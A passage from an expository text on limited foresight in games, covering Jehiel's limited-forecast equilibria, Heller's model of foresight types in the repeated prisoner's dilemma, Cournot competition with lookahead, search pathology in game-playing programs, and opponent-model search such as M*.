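The planner uses the average payoff over the horizon in place of the payoff from the whole game. Espinosa-Avila and Hernández-Quiroz (2013), in *Bounded rationality in a dynamic alternate game*, point out that this is a reasonable approximation when the game keeps the same form throughout. They study dominoes, a game whose form changes during play. Their players estimate the value of positions with rules of thumb, and can look further ahead when they can examine more positions. The number of possible continuations shrinks as players use up their tiles, so by examining the same number of positions they can eventually see to the end of the game. In one small example, the first player looks only one level ahead and plays the double two because it is her heaviest tile. She misses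 a line beginning with the double blank that could have won her 3 points.

Jehiel proved that his alternating game always has a solution if each player has a finite number of actions, and that the solutions are cyclical. They can be built backwards, because the players' forecasts at two successive moves determine what they will do there, and therefore the correct forecast at the move before. There are only finitely many possible forecasts, so this process must eventually return to an earlier pair and then repeat. A player may therefore act differently in the same position at different points in the cycle.

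The construction never refers to past play, which helps to explain his result that the length of the players' memories does not affect the set of solutions. It also makes cooperation difficult. In the alternating prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the only solution is for both players always to defect, whatever their horizons.

To see why, consider a player who is about to move. Cooperating lowers her payoff in the current period by 2 if her opponent is cooperating (3 instead of 5), but by only 1 if he is defecting (0 instead of 1). Later play depends on her move and not on his previous one, so any later benefit from cooperating is the same in both cases. If that benefit is large enough to make her cooperate when he cooperates, she will also cooperate when he defects, so he has no reason to cooperate. He also has no reason to cooperate if she cooperates only when he defects.

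Other payoffs can support tit-for-tat. Suppose a lone defector gets 3½, a lone cooperator gets 0, and each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation or 2 from mutual defection. With k = 2, a player facing cooperation gets 3 + 3 = 6 by cooperating and 3½ + 2 = 5½ by defecting, so she cooperates. Facing defection, she gets 0 + 3 = 3 by cooperating and 2 + 2 = 4 by defecting, so she defects. Both players therefore follow tit-for-tat and forecast it correctly. With k = 4, tit-for-tat fails because a player facing defection would get 9 by cooperating and 8 by defecting, so she would cooperate instead of punishing.

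Since solutions can change with the horizon, Jehiel also looked for "hyperstable" solutions, which hold for all sufficiently long horizons. He showed that they exist in alternating games where each player has two actions, except in special cases such as exact ties. Permanent defection is hyperstable in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. A modeller can use a hyperstable solution without knowing exactly how far ahead the players look, as long as they look far enough.

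### How a false forecast gives way

To illustrate the learning process described earlier, Jehiel uses two players with k = 2, so each forecasts only the other's reply. Player 1 chooses up or down, and player 2 chooses left or right. At first, player 1 believes that player 2 will answer up with left and down with right, so she always plays up. Player 2 believes that player 1 will play up whatever he does, so he always plays left.

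Ordinary play confirms both beliefs, but player 1 is wrong about what would happen if she played down. Player 2 would still answer with left, and player 1 would prefer that outcome. Jehiel calls this a self-confirming solution because the players' forecasts are correct for the moves they make but may be wrong for the moves they avoid.

Player 1 also has a second forecast, that left will follow either move. She ranks forecasts on three levels of plausibility, and this one starts at the bottom. Then she plays down by accident, player 2 answers with left, and the second forecast rises one level. She goes back to playing up, and because both forecasts predict left after up, later play does not lower the second one again. Another accidental down, perhaps much later, makes the two forecasts equally plausible, and she may switch to the second.

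Once she has switched, she plays down on purpose. This contradicts player 2's belief that she will always play up, and he may change his forecast as well. The players then settle into down and left. If a game has more than one limited forecast equilibrium, Jehiel's theorem does not determine which one will emerge.

### How uncertain assessments can produce cooperation

In the 1995 model, players ignore everything beyond the horizon. In *Repeated Games and Limited Forecasting*, Jehiel (1998) instead gave players a vague view of what lies beyond it, represented as randomness in how they judge their options. Jehiel (2001) developed this approach in *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation*. In each round, players correctly forecast play up to the horizon, but their assessment of later payoffs depends on a randomly varying "state of mind".

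In his 2001 model of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can cooperate permanently but can't defect permanently. In the standard theory of infinitely repeated games, permanent defection is always an equilibrium, and cooperation is possible only if players are patient enough.

As a simplified example, suppose a player's state of mind can make either action look better by up to a certain number of points, called the tilt.

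1. Players cooperate in every round only if they choose to cooperate in every state of mind. The advantage of cooperating within the horizon must therefore be larger than the largest tilt. Permanent defection has to meet the same test.
2. If both players defect whatever happens, defecting has an advantage of only 1 point, because a player gets 1 instead of 0 and nothing changes later. A tilt of more than 1 will sometimes lead someone to cooperate, and a forecast of permanent defection will then be wrong.
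3. Punishment can give cooperation a larger advantage. Suppose that after any defection both players defect for three rounds and then return to cooperation, and that the three rounds start again if anyone cooperates too early. With k = 4, cooperating now leads to 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 and defecting leads to 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, an advantage of 4.
4. The punishment must pass the test too. In its first round, defecting leads to 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6 and cooperating leads to 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, an advantage of 3. The advantage is larger in the next two rounds.

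If the largest tilt is between 1 and 3 points, the players carry out this pattern of cooperation and punishment in every state of mind, but they do not always carry out unconditional defection. A planner with k = 1 could not follow the pattern, because she would not foresee the punishment.

Patience matters because the tilt comes from payoffs beyond the horizon. With k = 4, discounting multiplies the tilt by δ⁴. The table assumes a largest tilt of 3.5 points before discounting. Unconditional defection has a 1-point advantage throughout.

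| δ | Largest tilt | Advantage of cooperating | Advantage of carrying out the punishment | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 4.00 | 3.00 | neither pattern |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 2.88 | 2.46 | cooperation only |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.69 | both |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | −0.25 | 1.25 | defection only |

Cooperation does best when players discount the future moderately. If they don't discount at all, their changing views of the distant future outweigh the punishments they can see, and if they discount heavily, those punishments no longer deter them. This is consistent with Jehiel's 1998 article, which suggests that cooperation may be easier to sustain when players are "not too patient".

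The economist Yuval Heller summarises the 2001 result as showing that in all equilibria players cooperate except in the first few rounds. The example allows such a path, since the players could begin in the punishment phase and cooperate from the fourth round on. Jehiel is more cautious in his own summary, where he says limited foresight "may sometimes" produce purely cooperative paths. The argument also depends on the kind of uncertainty players have. It requires states of mind that favour cooperation strongly enough to upset permanent defection, and it is not obvious that people who have only ever met defectors would have them.

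### Looking one and three steps ahead

Jehiel takes the players' horizons as given. Heller (2015), in *Three steps ahead*, asks why short foresight persists. Seeing one step further than an opponent can be a considerable advantage, and in simple games it takes little extra effort, so one might expect people to look further and further ahead until no short-sighted players remained.

In Heller's model, each player gets A if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets A + 1 and the other player gets 0. The game ends at a random time, usually after many rounds. Before it starts, each player acquires a level of foresight, which may have a cost. An L1 player learns that the game is ending only when the last round arrives. An L2 player learns this with two rounds left, an L3 player with three left, and so on. Each player observes the opponent's type with probability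 p.

Heller finds an equilibrium with only two types, L1 and L3. Players of both types follow a strategy called pavlov until they learn when the game will end. They cooperate if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defect if their choices differed. L1 players defect only in the last round. L3 players defect in the last two rounds, and also in the third-to-last round if they have observed that their opponent is another L3.

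When A = 5, p = ½ and foresight has no cost, the two types play the same way until the last three rounds. Their expected payoffs in those rounds are as follows.

| Type | Against L1 | Against L3 | Average when the types are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 | 5 + 0 + 1 = 6 | 8½ |
| L3 | 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 | 5 | 8½ |

The 5 for L3 against L3 is the average of four equally likely cases. If neither player observes the other's type, each gets 7. If both do, each gets 3. If only one does, that player gets 8 and the other gets 2.

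Against an L1 opponent, an L3 player earns one point more than an L1 player would, by defecting in the second-last round. Against an L3 opponent, an L1 player earns one point more than an L3 player would, because its short foresight works like a commitment not to defect early. An L3 player who recognises an L1 opponent knows that it won't defect early, and so cooperates for one round longer than against a recognised L3 opponent.

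Each type does relatively worse as it becomes more common. If 60 per cent of the population are L1, they average 9 and the L3 players 9.2, so L3 spreads. If only 40 per cent are L1, they average 8 against 7.8, and L1 spreads. In general, the share of L3 players settles at

(1 − c) / (p(A − 1))

where c is the cost of being L3 rather than L1.

Type L2 does worse than both, with an average of 8¼ in this example. Its players defect in the second-last round, so they lose the benefit of being recognisably harmless, but they learn about the end too late to defect in the third-last round. A player with more foresight than L3 gains nothing. It is still best to wait until three rounds remain before defecting, because the opponent may not have observed the player's type and may keep cooperating until then.

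The equilibrium requires a moderate p, between about 0.31 and 0.8 when A = 5 and there are no costs. If p is too low, players rarely observe each other's types, and short foresight brings too little benefit. If p is too high, they nearly always observe them, and each tries to defect before the other, which starts an arms race towards longer foresight.

Heller also shows that other populations are stable, including one in which everyone is L1 and always defects. His mixture of L1 and L3 is the only stable outcome if A is above 3, extra foresight takes little effort, and players cooperate early in the game as long as nobody has defected. He defends this last condition by showing how easily newcomers can displace the population that always defects. If A = 5 and the game has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round, players who use pavlov need to make up only about 0.25 per cent of the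 population to do better than the defectors. He shows that the other uncooperative populations he constructs have the same weakness, but he only conjectures that uncooperative strategies in general do.

Foresight in this model differs from a planning horizon. A planner with k = 1 defects in every round because she ignores all later payoffs, but an L1 player cooperates until the last round because her strategy does well over the whole expected length of the game. L1 players lack early knowledge of the end or, as Heller interprets it, early awareness of what the end implies.

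The two kinds of foresight also affect play differently. Against tit-for-tat with a known last round, every planner who doesn't discount and has k of at least 2 defects only in that round, so an observer can infer almost nothing about k from when she defects. In Heller's equilibrium, L1 players start defecting in the last round and L3 players one or two rounds earlier, so an observer can infer a player's type from the timing.

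## When a longer horizon helps and when it hurts

Heller's short-sighted players do well because some of their opponents recognise them and hold back. Jehiel describes a game in which a player loses a third of her income by looking one move further ahead, even though all her forecasts are correct. In other games, a longer horizon helps one player and harms the others, or makes a planner rely on worse estimates.

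### A player who loses by looking ahead

In Jehiel's game, the players alternate moves as described earlier, and each move lasts until the same player's next turn. Player 1 chooses U or D, and player 2 chooses L or R. After every move, both players collect the payoffs for the current pair of actions. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| D | 3, 5 | 1, 6 |

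Player 2 has k = 2, and neither player discounts.

Suppose first that player 1 has k = 1. She answers L with D, which gives her 3 instead of 1, and answers R with U, which gives her 2 instead of 1. Player 2 knows this. If she is currently playing D, he can play L for 5 now and another 5 after her reply, or R for 6 now and only 2 after she switches to U. He plays L on every turn, so she averages 3 and he averages 5.

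Now give player 1 a horizon of k = 2. Her reply to R depends on what she expects him to do next:

- If she expects L next, whatever she does, she answers R with D, because 1 + 3 = 4 is more than the 2 + 1 = 3 she would get from U.
- If she expects R next, whatever she does, she answers R with U, because 2 + 2 = 4 is more than 1 + 1 = 2.

She answers L with D in both cases. Player 2 therefore plays L when she would punish R by switching to U, and R when she would stay at D, because R then gives him 6 + 6 = 12 and L gives him only 5 + 5 = 10. The only consistent pattern is for him to alternate, playing R when she expects L next and L on his following turn, when she expects R next. The same comparisons hold if she is playing U, so her prediction of his next move is correct whatever she plays.

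She still plays D on every turn, but now gets 3 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 2. His average rises to 5½. Looking further than two moves ahead would not help her, because k = 2 gives the same result as perfect foresight in this game.

Her short horizon was valuable because it made her certain to punish R. With more foresight, she sometimes sees that L is coming anyway and that punishing R isn't worthwhile. She plays D every time in both cases, so someone who recorded only her moves could not tell which horizon she had.

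### Two firms choosing quantities

In Cournot's model of duopoly, two firms make the same product and each decides how much to produce. Suppose the price is 1 − Q when total output is Q, and production costs nothing. A firm that produces q while its rival produces r then earns q(1 − q − r). The firms take turns adjusting their quantities.

A firm with k = 1 does best by producing (1 − r)/2. When both firms follow this rule, each settles at an output of 1/3. The price is then 1/3 and each firm earns 1/9.

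A firm with k = 2 adds this period's profit to its profit after the rival's reply. If it uses naive lookahead, it expects a reply of (1 − q)/2, so it maximises

q(1 − q − r) + q(1 − q − (1 − q)/2) = q(1 − q − r) + q(1 − q)/2

The derivative is zero at q = 1/2 − r/3, the same rule that Mirrokni and colleagues obtain. Two firms that follow it settle at 3/8 each. Total output rises by 12.5 per cent, from 2/3 to 3/4, and the price falls to 1/4. Social surplus, the combined gain of buyers and sellers, is Q − Q²/2 in this market and rises by about 5.5 per cent, from 4/9 to 15/32. Buyers gain more than the whole increase, because each firm's profit falls by about 16 per cent, to 3/32.

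Each firm produces more because it expects its rival to produce less in response. When both firms produce 3/8, each predicts that the other will cut back to 5/16 on the next turn. The other firm also has k = 2 and stays at 3/8, so both make the same wrong prediction on every turn. If they kept k = 2 but forecast each other's replies correctly, as Jehiel's rule requires, they would settle at about 0.35 each, only 5 per cent above the myopic level. More than half of the extra output therefore comes from the mistaken predictions, which firms with any experience of each other might well stop making.

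Under naive lookahead, output is highest at k = 2. Mirrokni and colleagues' recursion gives an output of about 0.370 per firm at k = 3 and 0.372 at k = 4. As the horizon grows, output settles 10.9 per cent above its myopic level and surplus settles 4.9 per cent above its own.

The result changes if a firm with k = 2 counts only its final payoff, the profit after the rival's reply. It then maximises q(1 − q)/2 and produces 1/2, whatever the rival is currently producing. A myopic rival responds by producing 1/4. These quantities match those in Heinrich von Stackelberg's model, in which a leader commits to a quantity and a follower responds. Mirrokni and colleagues also obtain this match, so a difference in horizons alone can turn one firm into a leader. Total output is again 3/4, but the leader earns 1/8 and the follower 1/16.

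The table gives a firm's profit per period once quantities have settled, for each combination of horizons under naive lookahead.

| Own horizon | Rival's horizon | Firms with k = 2 add up both payoffs | Firms with k = 2 count only the final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.090 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.094 | 0 |

When firms add up both payoffs, each does better with k = 2 whatever its rival's horizon, but if both choose k = 2, each earns less than if both were myopic. The choice of horizon is then a prisoner's dilemma. When firms count only the final payoff, a longer horizon helps against a myopic rival but hurts against a far-sighted one, because two far-sighted firms each produce 1/2 and drive the price to zero.

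### Shared costs, auctions and traffic

Mirrokni and colleagues also ask how a longer horizon affects the players' combined result. For most of the games they study, they compare the worst outcome that lookahead can lead to with the best possible one. With more than two players, a planner also has to guess who will move next. In their worst-case version, she assumes it will be whoever would hurt her most, and in their average-case version, she assumes every player is equally likely to move next.

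Foresight clearly helps when players share costs. Suppose ten travellers share a route that costs 9 in total, so each pays 0.9, and a new route would cost 1. Myopic travellers stay where they are, because anyone who switched alone would pay the full 1. A traveller with a horizon of k = 2 sees that once she has switched, the next traveller to choose will switch too, to pay 0.5 on the new route instead of 1 on the old one. She switches, and the others follow without any agreement. Mirrokni and colleagues prove that in games of this kind with n players and a horizon of k, total cost is at most n/k times the minimum, whereas myopic players can end up paying n times the minimum.

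Their auction results also favour foresight, though the comparison is less direct. Search engines rank advertisers by bid and charge each winner the next lower bid for every click. Myopic equilibria can be arbitrarily inefficient. With one position for sale, an advertiser who values a click at 1 might bid 200 while another, who values it at 100, bids nothing. The first wins and pays nothing, and the second would have to pay 200 per click to displace it.

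With k = 2, every equilibrium is optimal in the worst-case version and within a constant factor of optimal in the average-case version. In one average-case equilibrium with four bidders, the positions that attract 35, 26, 25 and 20 clicks go to bidders who value a click at 82, 83, 100 and 93 respectively. The total value is 9,388, about 97 per cent of the 9,633 that the best arrangement would give. But Mirrokni and colleagues also assume "balanced" bids, under which a bidder without a position bids what a click is worth to them. That assumption alone rules out the bad equilibrium in the previous paragraph, so the longer horizon may not fully explain the better results.

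A longer horizon has no clear benefit in traffic networks where delay rises in proportion to the number of users. When drivers plan with a horizon of k = 2, total delay in equilibrium is at most (1 + √5)², or about 10.5, times the minimum. Total delay for myopic drivers is also limited to a fixed multiple of the minimum. Both figures are upper limits, so they do not show which drivers would face longer delays in practice.

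Some games leave players stuck in a bad pattern however far they look. In one example, seven players belong to seven groups of three, and every pair of players meets in exactly one group. In each of her groups, a player can cooperate for a guaranteed 1 point or compete for a prize of 2 points that only one member can win. The player whose turn it is can always win the prize in all three of her groups, and each later mover can take at most one of those prizes from her. With a horizon of k = 3, she expects at least 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 points from competing and 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 from cooperating, so she competes. When everyone does this, the groups earn 14 points in total, out of a possible 28. In larger versions, where the group size equals k, players get 2/(k + 1) of the possible total.

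Mirrokni and colleagues also construct a game in which a longer horizon makes the total value much lower. Two players each choose B, T or G, and each receives the amount that her own choice adds to the total. The total is 12 if both choose B and can be arbitrarily large if both choose G, say 1,000. Players with k = 2 count only the payoff after the other's reply. They expect 6 from B, 4 from T and 5 from G, so both choose B and the total is 12. Myopic players move away from B, because T adds 991 to the total when the other player has chosen B. They both end up at G, for a total of 1,000.

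In this example, the longer horizon hurts society but slightly benefits the players, who receive 6 each when both choose B and 5 each when both choose G. This is because each payoff includes only what one player's choice adds once the other has chosen.

### Full foresight in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, unlike in Jehiel's game, a player facing a perfect opponent is guaranteed not to do worse by moving from limited to full foresight. Let v be the value of the zero-sum game, the payoff player 1 gets when both sides play perfectly. A perfect player 2 can hold player 1 to v or less whatever she does. Player 1 gets exactly v with full foresight and can't get more with a shorter horizon.

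Jehiel calls this a weak reason to want a longer horizon, because it compares a limited horizon only with a complete one and leaves two cases uncovered. One is a partial increase in the horizon, which can still do harm. Suppose player 1 can stop and collect 1 from her opponent, or carry on. If she carries on, neither player pays in the first period, he pays her 2 in the second, and she pays him 5 in the third. With k = 1 she sees no gain from carrying on, so she stops. With k = 2 she sees the payment of 2, so she carries on and ends up losing 3. With k = 3 she sees the whole game and stops again.

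The guarantee also requires a perfect opponent. Suppose a chess player can either force a draw or launch an attack that wins unless the defender finds a sacrifice whose benefit appears six moves later. A perfect player sees the sacrifice and takes the draw, but a player with k = 3 misses it and attacks. If the defender also has k = 3, the attacker wins and so does better than the perfect player, though only by luck. In the poker experiments described in the next section, Kroer and Sandholm examine how lookahead depth affects play in zero-sum games with hidden cards.

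### When deeper search makes decisions worse

Programmers had long observed that chess programs play better when they search deeper. In 1980 Donald Beal tried to calculate the size of the benefit and was surprised to find that his model predicted deeper search would make play worse. *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999) sets out this analysis and his later explanation of why chess is different.

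Beal's model can be used to calculate how likely a program is to misjudge a position after looking one move ahead. Every position is either won or lost for the player to move, and the frontier value is wrong with a small probability p. The program works back from the frontier by the recursion described earlier. If there are two options at every move and the balance of wins and losses is the same at every depth, about 38 per cent of positions must be lost for the player to move.

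1. If the position is lost, both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. An error about either one makes the position look won, so the chance of misjudging it is about 2p.
2. If exactly one move wins, which happens in 47 per cent of positions, the program goes wrong only if it misjudges that move. The chance is about p.
3. If both moves win, the program has to misjudge both at once, and Beal treats this as negligible.

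The average is 0.38 × 2p + 0.47 × p, or about 1.24p. Each further move of lookahead multiplies the error rate by 1.24, as long as errors remain rare. With 40 options, roughly as many as in chess, the multiplier is 2.82.

Dana Nau found the same effect independently and called it pathology. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) studies a game that Judea Pearl had designed for other purposes. The board is a grid of squares, each marked 1 or 0 at random. One player cuts it vertically into equal parts and keeps one, the other does the same horizontally with what remains, and they alternate until a single square is left. The player who moved last wins if that square is a 1. The obvious way to value a position at the search frontier is to count the 1s still on the board.

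Nau considered positions with two options, one winning and one losing, so guessing would be right half the time. With 15 moves left, a program with a horizon of k = 1 chooses correctly 58.8 per cent of the time. This falls almost steadily as the horizon grows, to 50.1 per cent at k = 13. At k = 14 it jumps to 100 per cent, because with one move to go the count identifies the winner exactly.

The frontier values become much more accurate towards the end of this game. With three moves left, a program with k = 1 is right 95 per cent of the time. Deeper searches lead to worse decisions even though they use these much more accurate estimates, so the problem is not that the estimates fail to improve with depth.

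*Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) compares Pearl's game with a version in which neighbouring positions resemble each other. Each move in this version adds or subtracts a point at random, and a final square counts as a 1 if the points on the way to it add up to more than zero, so positions that share most of their history tend to have the same result. The table gives the percentage of correct choices with seven moves left, from simulations of 3,200 games for each version.

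| Horizon k | Pearl's game, 2 options | Pearl's game, 5 options | Similar neighbours, 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2 | 59.4 | 96.9 |
| 2 | 76.9 | 56.6 | 99.2 |
| 3 | 77.7 | 55.9 | 99.2 |
| 4 | 79.7 | 55.5 | 99.6 |
| 5 | 81.1 | 53.8 | 99.8 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

More options make the problem worse. Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, explains that with b options, each step back from the frontier keeps one out of every b values and removes the extremes. If the frontier values are coarse, only two different values may remain after a few steps. Nau proves that in games with enough options, deeper search makes it increasingly likely that all the moves receive the same top score, in which case the planner has to choose at random.

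Similar neighbours remove the problem because a player with one winning move usually has several, so misjudging one of them does no harm. When Beal added this feature to his model, he found that with 16 options, lookahead reduces errors once more than about 30 per cent of positions are given successors that are all alike. He then checked a real chess ending, king and pawn against king, with the pawn on a rook's file. All the moves led to the same result in 17,773 positions and to different results in only 2,870. If similar positions were not clustered together, he would have expected about 5,000 and 15,000. Woodford's point that lookahead makes up for imprecise frontier values therefore seems sound for games like chess, but not for every game.

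Deeper search is also less likely to hurt when a game can end early. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran a game-playing program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made the program's decisions worse when the function recognised wins only at the end of the game, but not when it recognised them at earlier stages.

Pathology also occurs outside artificial games. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found cases of it in two chess endgames, a modified form of the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle, and concluded that it is more common than researchers had thought. It can also affect programs that do not search to a fixed depth, such as those using Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used to play Go. This method builds its tree one position at a time and averages the results below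 each move. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) prove that the method can get worse with more search in games where every wrong move loses, even if it evaluates each position perfectly. Their theorem assumes an extreme setting in which the program spreads its search almost evenly over good and bad moves, but their experiments also show the effect in a range of artificial games.

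A planner can reduce the damage by treating frontier values as uncertain. Nau tried a procedure that takes each value to be a probability of winning and combines the probabilities as it passes them back up the tree. It avoided pathology in Pearl's game and chose correctly more often than the usual method. But in a tournament of 3,200 games between the two methods, it won only slightly more games.

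Jehiel stresses that his own example works differently. His player 1 makes no errors, and better frontier values would not help her. She loses because player 2 changes his behaviour in response to hers. If he kept playing L regardless, she would average 3 with either horizon. Pathology can occur without such a reaction, and *Thinking Too Much* describes it as a practical problem even in pathfinding, where there is no opponent. A player who does worse after extending her horizon should therefore check whether her opponent has changed his play before she blames her estimates.

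### Does seeing further win games between people?

McKinney and Van Huyck (2006) tested the value of a longer horizon with human players in *Does seeing more deeply into a game increase one's chances of winning?* They estimated how deeply each subject could see into games of Nim, then looked at contests between subjects in games too deep for either to solve. The subject with the higher estimate won 63 per cent of the time, and more often when the difference between the two estimates was larger. Knowing which side would win with perfect play did not help predict the results.

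The race to 10 shows how such an advantage can arise. Suppose one player has k = 3 and the other k = 2, and both use naive lookahead with equal frontier values, as before. Neither sees far enough to find the right opening move, but the player with k = 3 can find the right move when she faces 5, whereas her opponent cannot. She wins 64 per cent of games when she moves first and 69 per cent when she moves second, even though the first player would always win under perfect play. If her horizon is 4 instead of 3, she wins 74 per cent overall.

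The experiment is consistent with this account, but it doesn't show that foresight alone explains the result. Subjects who see many moves ahead in Nim may also concentrate better, or they may have noticed some of the patterns that mark a lost position. Recognizing such patterns can substitute for a long horizon, as in Shannon's example.

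## Computing the best play against a shorter-sighted opponent

A player who looks further ahead than her opponent can find correct moves that he misses. If she also knows his horizon, she can choose moves that lead to positions he is likely to misplay.

### Choosing between two losing moves

In the race to 10, a player who faces 1 must leave 2 or 3. A perfect opponent wins from either, so full backward induction gives the two moves the same value. But suppose her opponent uses naive lookahead with k = 4 and equal frontier values. That is enough to find the right move from 3, but he needs k = 5 to find it from 2. If she leaves 3, he leaves 4 and wins. If she leaves 2, he can't tell his moves apart and picks one at random. Half the time he leaves 3, and she then leaves 4 and wins.

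The table gives her chance of winning from 1, in per cent, if she plays as well as possible afterwards.

| His horizon | She leaves 2 | She leaves 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 75 | 75 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0 |

The choice matters only at k = 4, but leaving 2 is never worse, so she can leave 2 whatever she believes about his horizon. If an opponent with k = 4 moves first, she wins 75 per cent of games by leaving 2, compared with 62.5 per cent if she picks at random whenever she faces 1.

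She risks nothing here, because a perfect opponent would beat her anyway. *Searching with Opponent Models* (Donkers, 2003) describes a similar method that Peter Jansen devised for chess players defending lost endings. Among equally good moves, the defender picks the one that leaves the opponent with the smallest share of correct replies. Jansen's rule would not help her choose between 2 and 3 in the race, because exactly one of the opponent's two replies is correct in each case, but the two positions differ in how far ahead he has to look to find it.

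### Simulating the opponent's search

Carmel and Markovitch (1996), in *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search*, gave a general method called M*. At each position where the opponent would move, the planner simulates his search, using his horizon and his evaluation function (the formula he uses to value positions at his horizon). She then assumes that he will play the move that search finds.

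Let V₀ be her evaluation function, V₁ his, and d his horizon. Both functions score positions from her side, so he looks for low values of V₁. If she looks n more moves ahead from position s, its value to her is

- v(s, n) = V₀(s), if n = 0 or the game is over;
- v(s, n) = the highest v(s′, n − 1) among the positions s′ that she can move to, if it is her turn;
- v(s, n) = v(s*, n − 1), if it is his turn, where s* is the position he would move to after searching d moves ahead from s with V₁.

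Minimax, the usual name for Shannon's method, differs only in the last line, where she assumes that he will pick the reply with the lowest value on her scale.

Donkers gives a small tree in which the two methods lead to different moves. If the planner goes left, she ends up with 7 under either method. If she goes right, the opponent has two replies:

| His reply | Her score, V₀ | His score, V₁ |
|---|---|---|
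| P | 8 | 6 |
| Q | 6 | 7 |

With minimax, she expects him to reply with Q, so going right is worth 6 to her and she goes left. With M*, she expects him to reply with P, because he scores it lower than Q, so going right is worth 8 and she goes right. He may misjudge the replies because his scoring formula is poor, or because he uses the same formula as she does but looks a few moves less far ahead.

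If she is wrong about him and he shares her evaluation function, he plays Q and she gets 6. Going right gives up a safe 7 for either 8 or 6, so she should do it only if she is more than 50 per cent sure of her model.

The opponent may also have a model of the player. Carmel and Markovitch (1994), in *The M\* Algorithm*, define a player as a strategy together with a model of the opponent, who is another player of the same kind. The chain ends with a player who uses minimax. M\* therefore separates how far ahead each player looks from how many times they reason about each other. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the number of searches grows exponentially with the number of nested models.

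### Which branches she can skip

Minimax programs avoid most of their work through alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot change the decision. In Donkers's tree, suppose the planner knows that going left is worth 7 and then sees that Q would leave her with 6. With minimax she can stop there, because it assumes her opponent will choose Q or something worse for her. With M* she must also examine P, because he may prefer it.

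Carmel and Markovitch proved that pruning is impossible in the general case but becomes possible if there is a limit on how far the two evaluation functions can differ. If the two players' scores for a position in the tree could never differ by more than ½, he would score Q at 6½ or less. He would choose another reply only if he scored it no higher than Q, so she would score that reply at 7 or less. Going right could then not beat going left, so she could skip P. In the actual tree, the two scores for P differ by 2, so she has to evaluate it.

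If the opponent uses minimax, the player modelling him can always prune inside her simulation of his search, because it is then an ordinary minimax search that scores positions on a single scale.

### Opponents who search less deeply

A group in Maastricht that included Hiroyuki Iida independently developed the same idea, for a single model without nesting, and called it opponent-model search. *Strategies anticipating a difference in search depth using opponent-model search* (van den Herik, Iida and colleagues, 2000) studies a version called (D,d) opponent-model search, in which the planner looks D moves ahead and assumes that her opponent looks only d moves ahead. In the paper's examples and experiments, both players use the same evaluation function.

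The method is useful only if D is at least d + 2. His search starts one move later than hers, so with D = d + 1 the two searches end at the same positions, and she would predict the same reply with minimax.

The race follows this rule. A planner who faces 1 and an opponent with d = 4 needs D = 6 to see why she should leave 2. At that depth, she sees that leaving 3 loses for certain, while leaving 2 loses only if the opponent happens to choose correctly. With D = 5, the outcome of both moves still looks undecided.

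This assumes that she treats his random choices as equally likely. Donkers's safer rule is to assume that when the opponent rates two replies equally, he picks the one worse for her. Under that rule she expects him to leave 4 from 2, so both of her moves appear to lose and she has no reason to prefer either. An exploiter's decision can therefore depend on how the opponent breaks ties, which people would not normally think to record.

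Donkers's formulas also simplify the opponent's rolling horizon. In them, he searches one fixed set of positions, and beyond that set the planner assumes that he will make whatever move is worst for her. The formulas therefore describe his next reply better than his later ones, but she limits the problem by planning again before he makes those later replies.

### How much a correct model gains

Donkers reports that in the checkers experiments, programs using M* with a correct model of the opponent beat minimax, and their advantage grew with the difference in search depth or in the quality of the evaluation functions. According to *online papers*, an annotated list of work on learning in games, modelling helped most in Carmel and Markovitch's earlier tic-tac-toe and checkers experiments when the modelling program was stronger than its opponent.

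Part of the gain in checkers may come from correcting an error in minimax rather than from exploiting the opponent's weaknesses. Both programs used an evaluation function that rewarded a lead in material and slightly penalised the total number of pieces on the board, so exchanges tended to raise both programs' scores. A minimax program reversed the sign of its own evaluation to get the opponent's, and so wrongly treated having fewer pieces on the board as bad for the opponent. A program with the correct opponent model avoided this error. Donkers suggests that a nonzero-sum game would describe the situation better.

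Van den Herik and colleagues tested (D,d) search on random trees and in Othello, again with perfect knowledge of the opponent. It seemed to do better than minimax search to the same depth D, by up to 4 per cent when the gap between D and d was large. Donkers notes that they did not show the improvement was statistically significant.

These gains are modest for a planner who knows exactly how her opponent thinks, and simulating him takes computing time that she might do better to use for searching deeper. In an early experiment with the game of kalah, Slagle and Dixon's method, which took into account how many good moves each player had, beat minimax by an average of 0.21 stones per game. Minimax with one extra move of lookahead won by 1.61. Slagle and Dixon searched only two moves deep, so the figures may not carry over to stronger programs.

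### Overrating the opponent's mistakes

A planner who expects a mistake that her opponent doesn't make may do worse than if she had ignored his weaknesses. The chess player described earlier can choose between a certain draw and an attack that fails only against a deep sacrifice. She attacks if she thinks her opponent has d = 3, but if he actually has d = 7, he finds the sacrifice and she loses a game she could have drawn.

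Iida's group measured this with two quantities, possible gain and risk. The possible gain is what she gains over minimax if her model is right. The risk is what she loses compared with minimax if he plays by her own evaluation function. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, both quantities are 1 in the chess example. Members of the group proposed choosing moves by the ratio of possible gain to risk, but did not say how to compute it efficiently.

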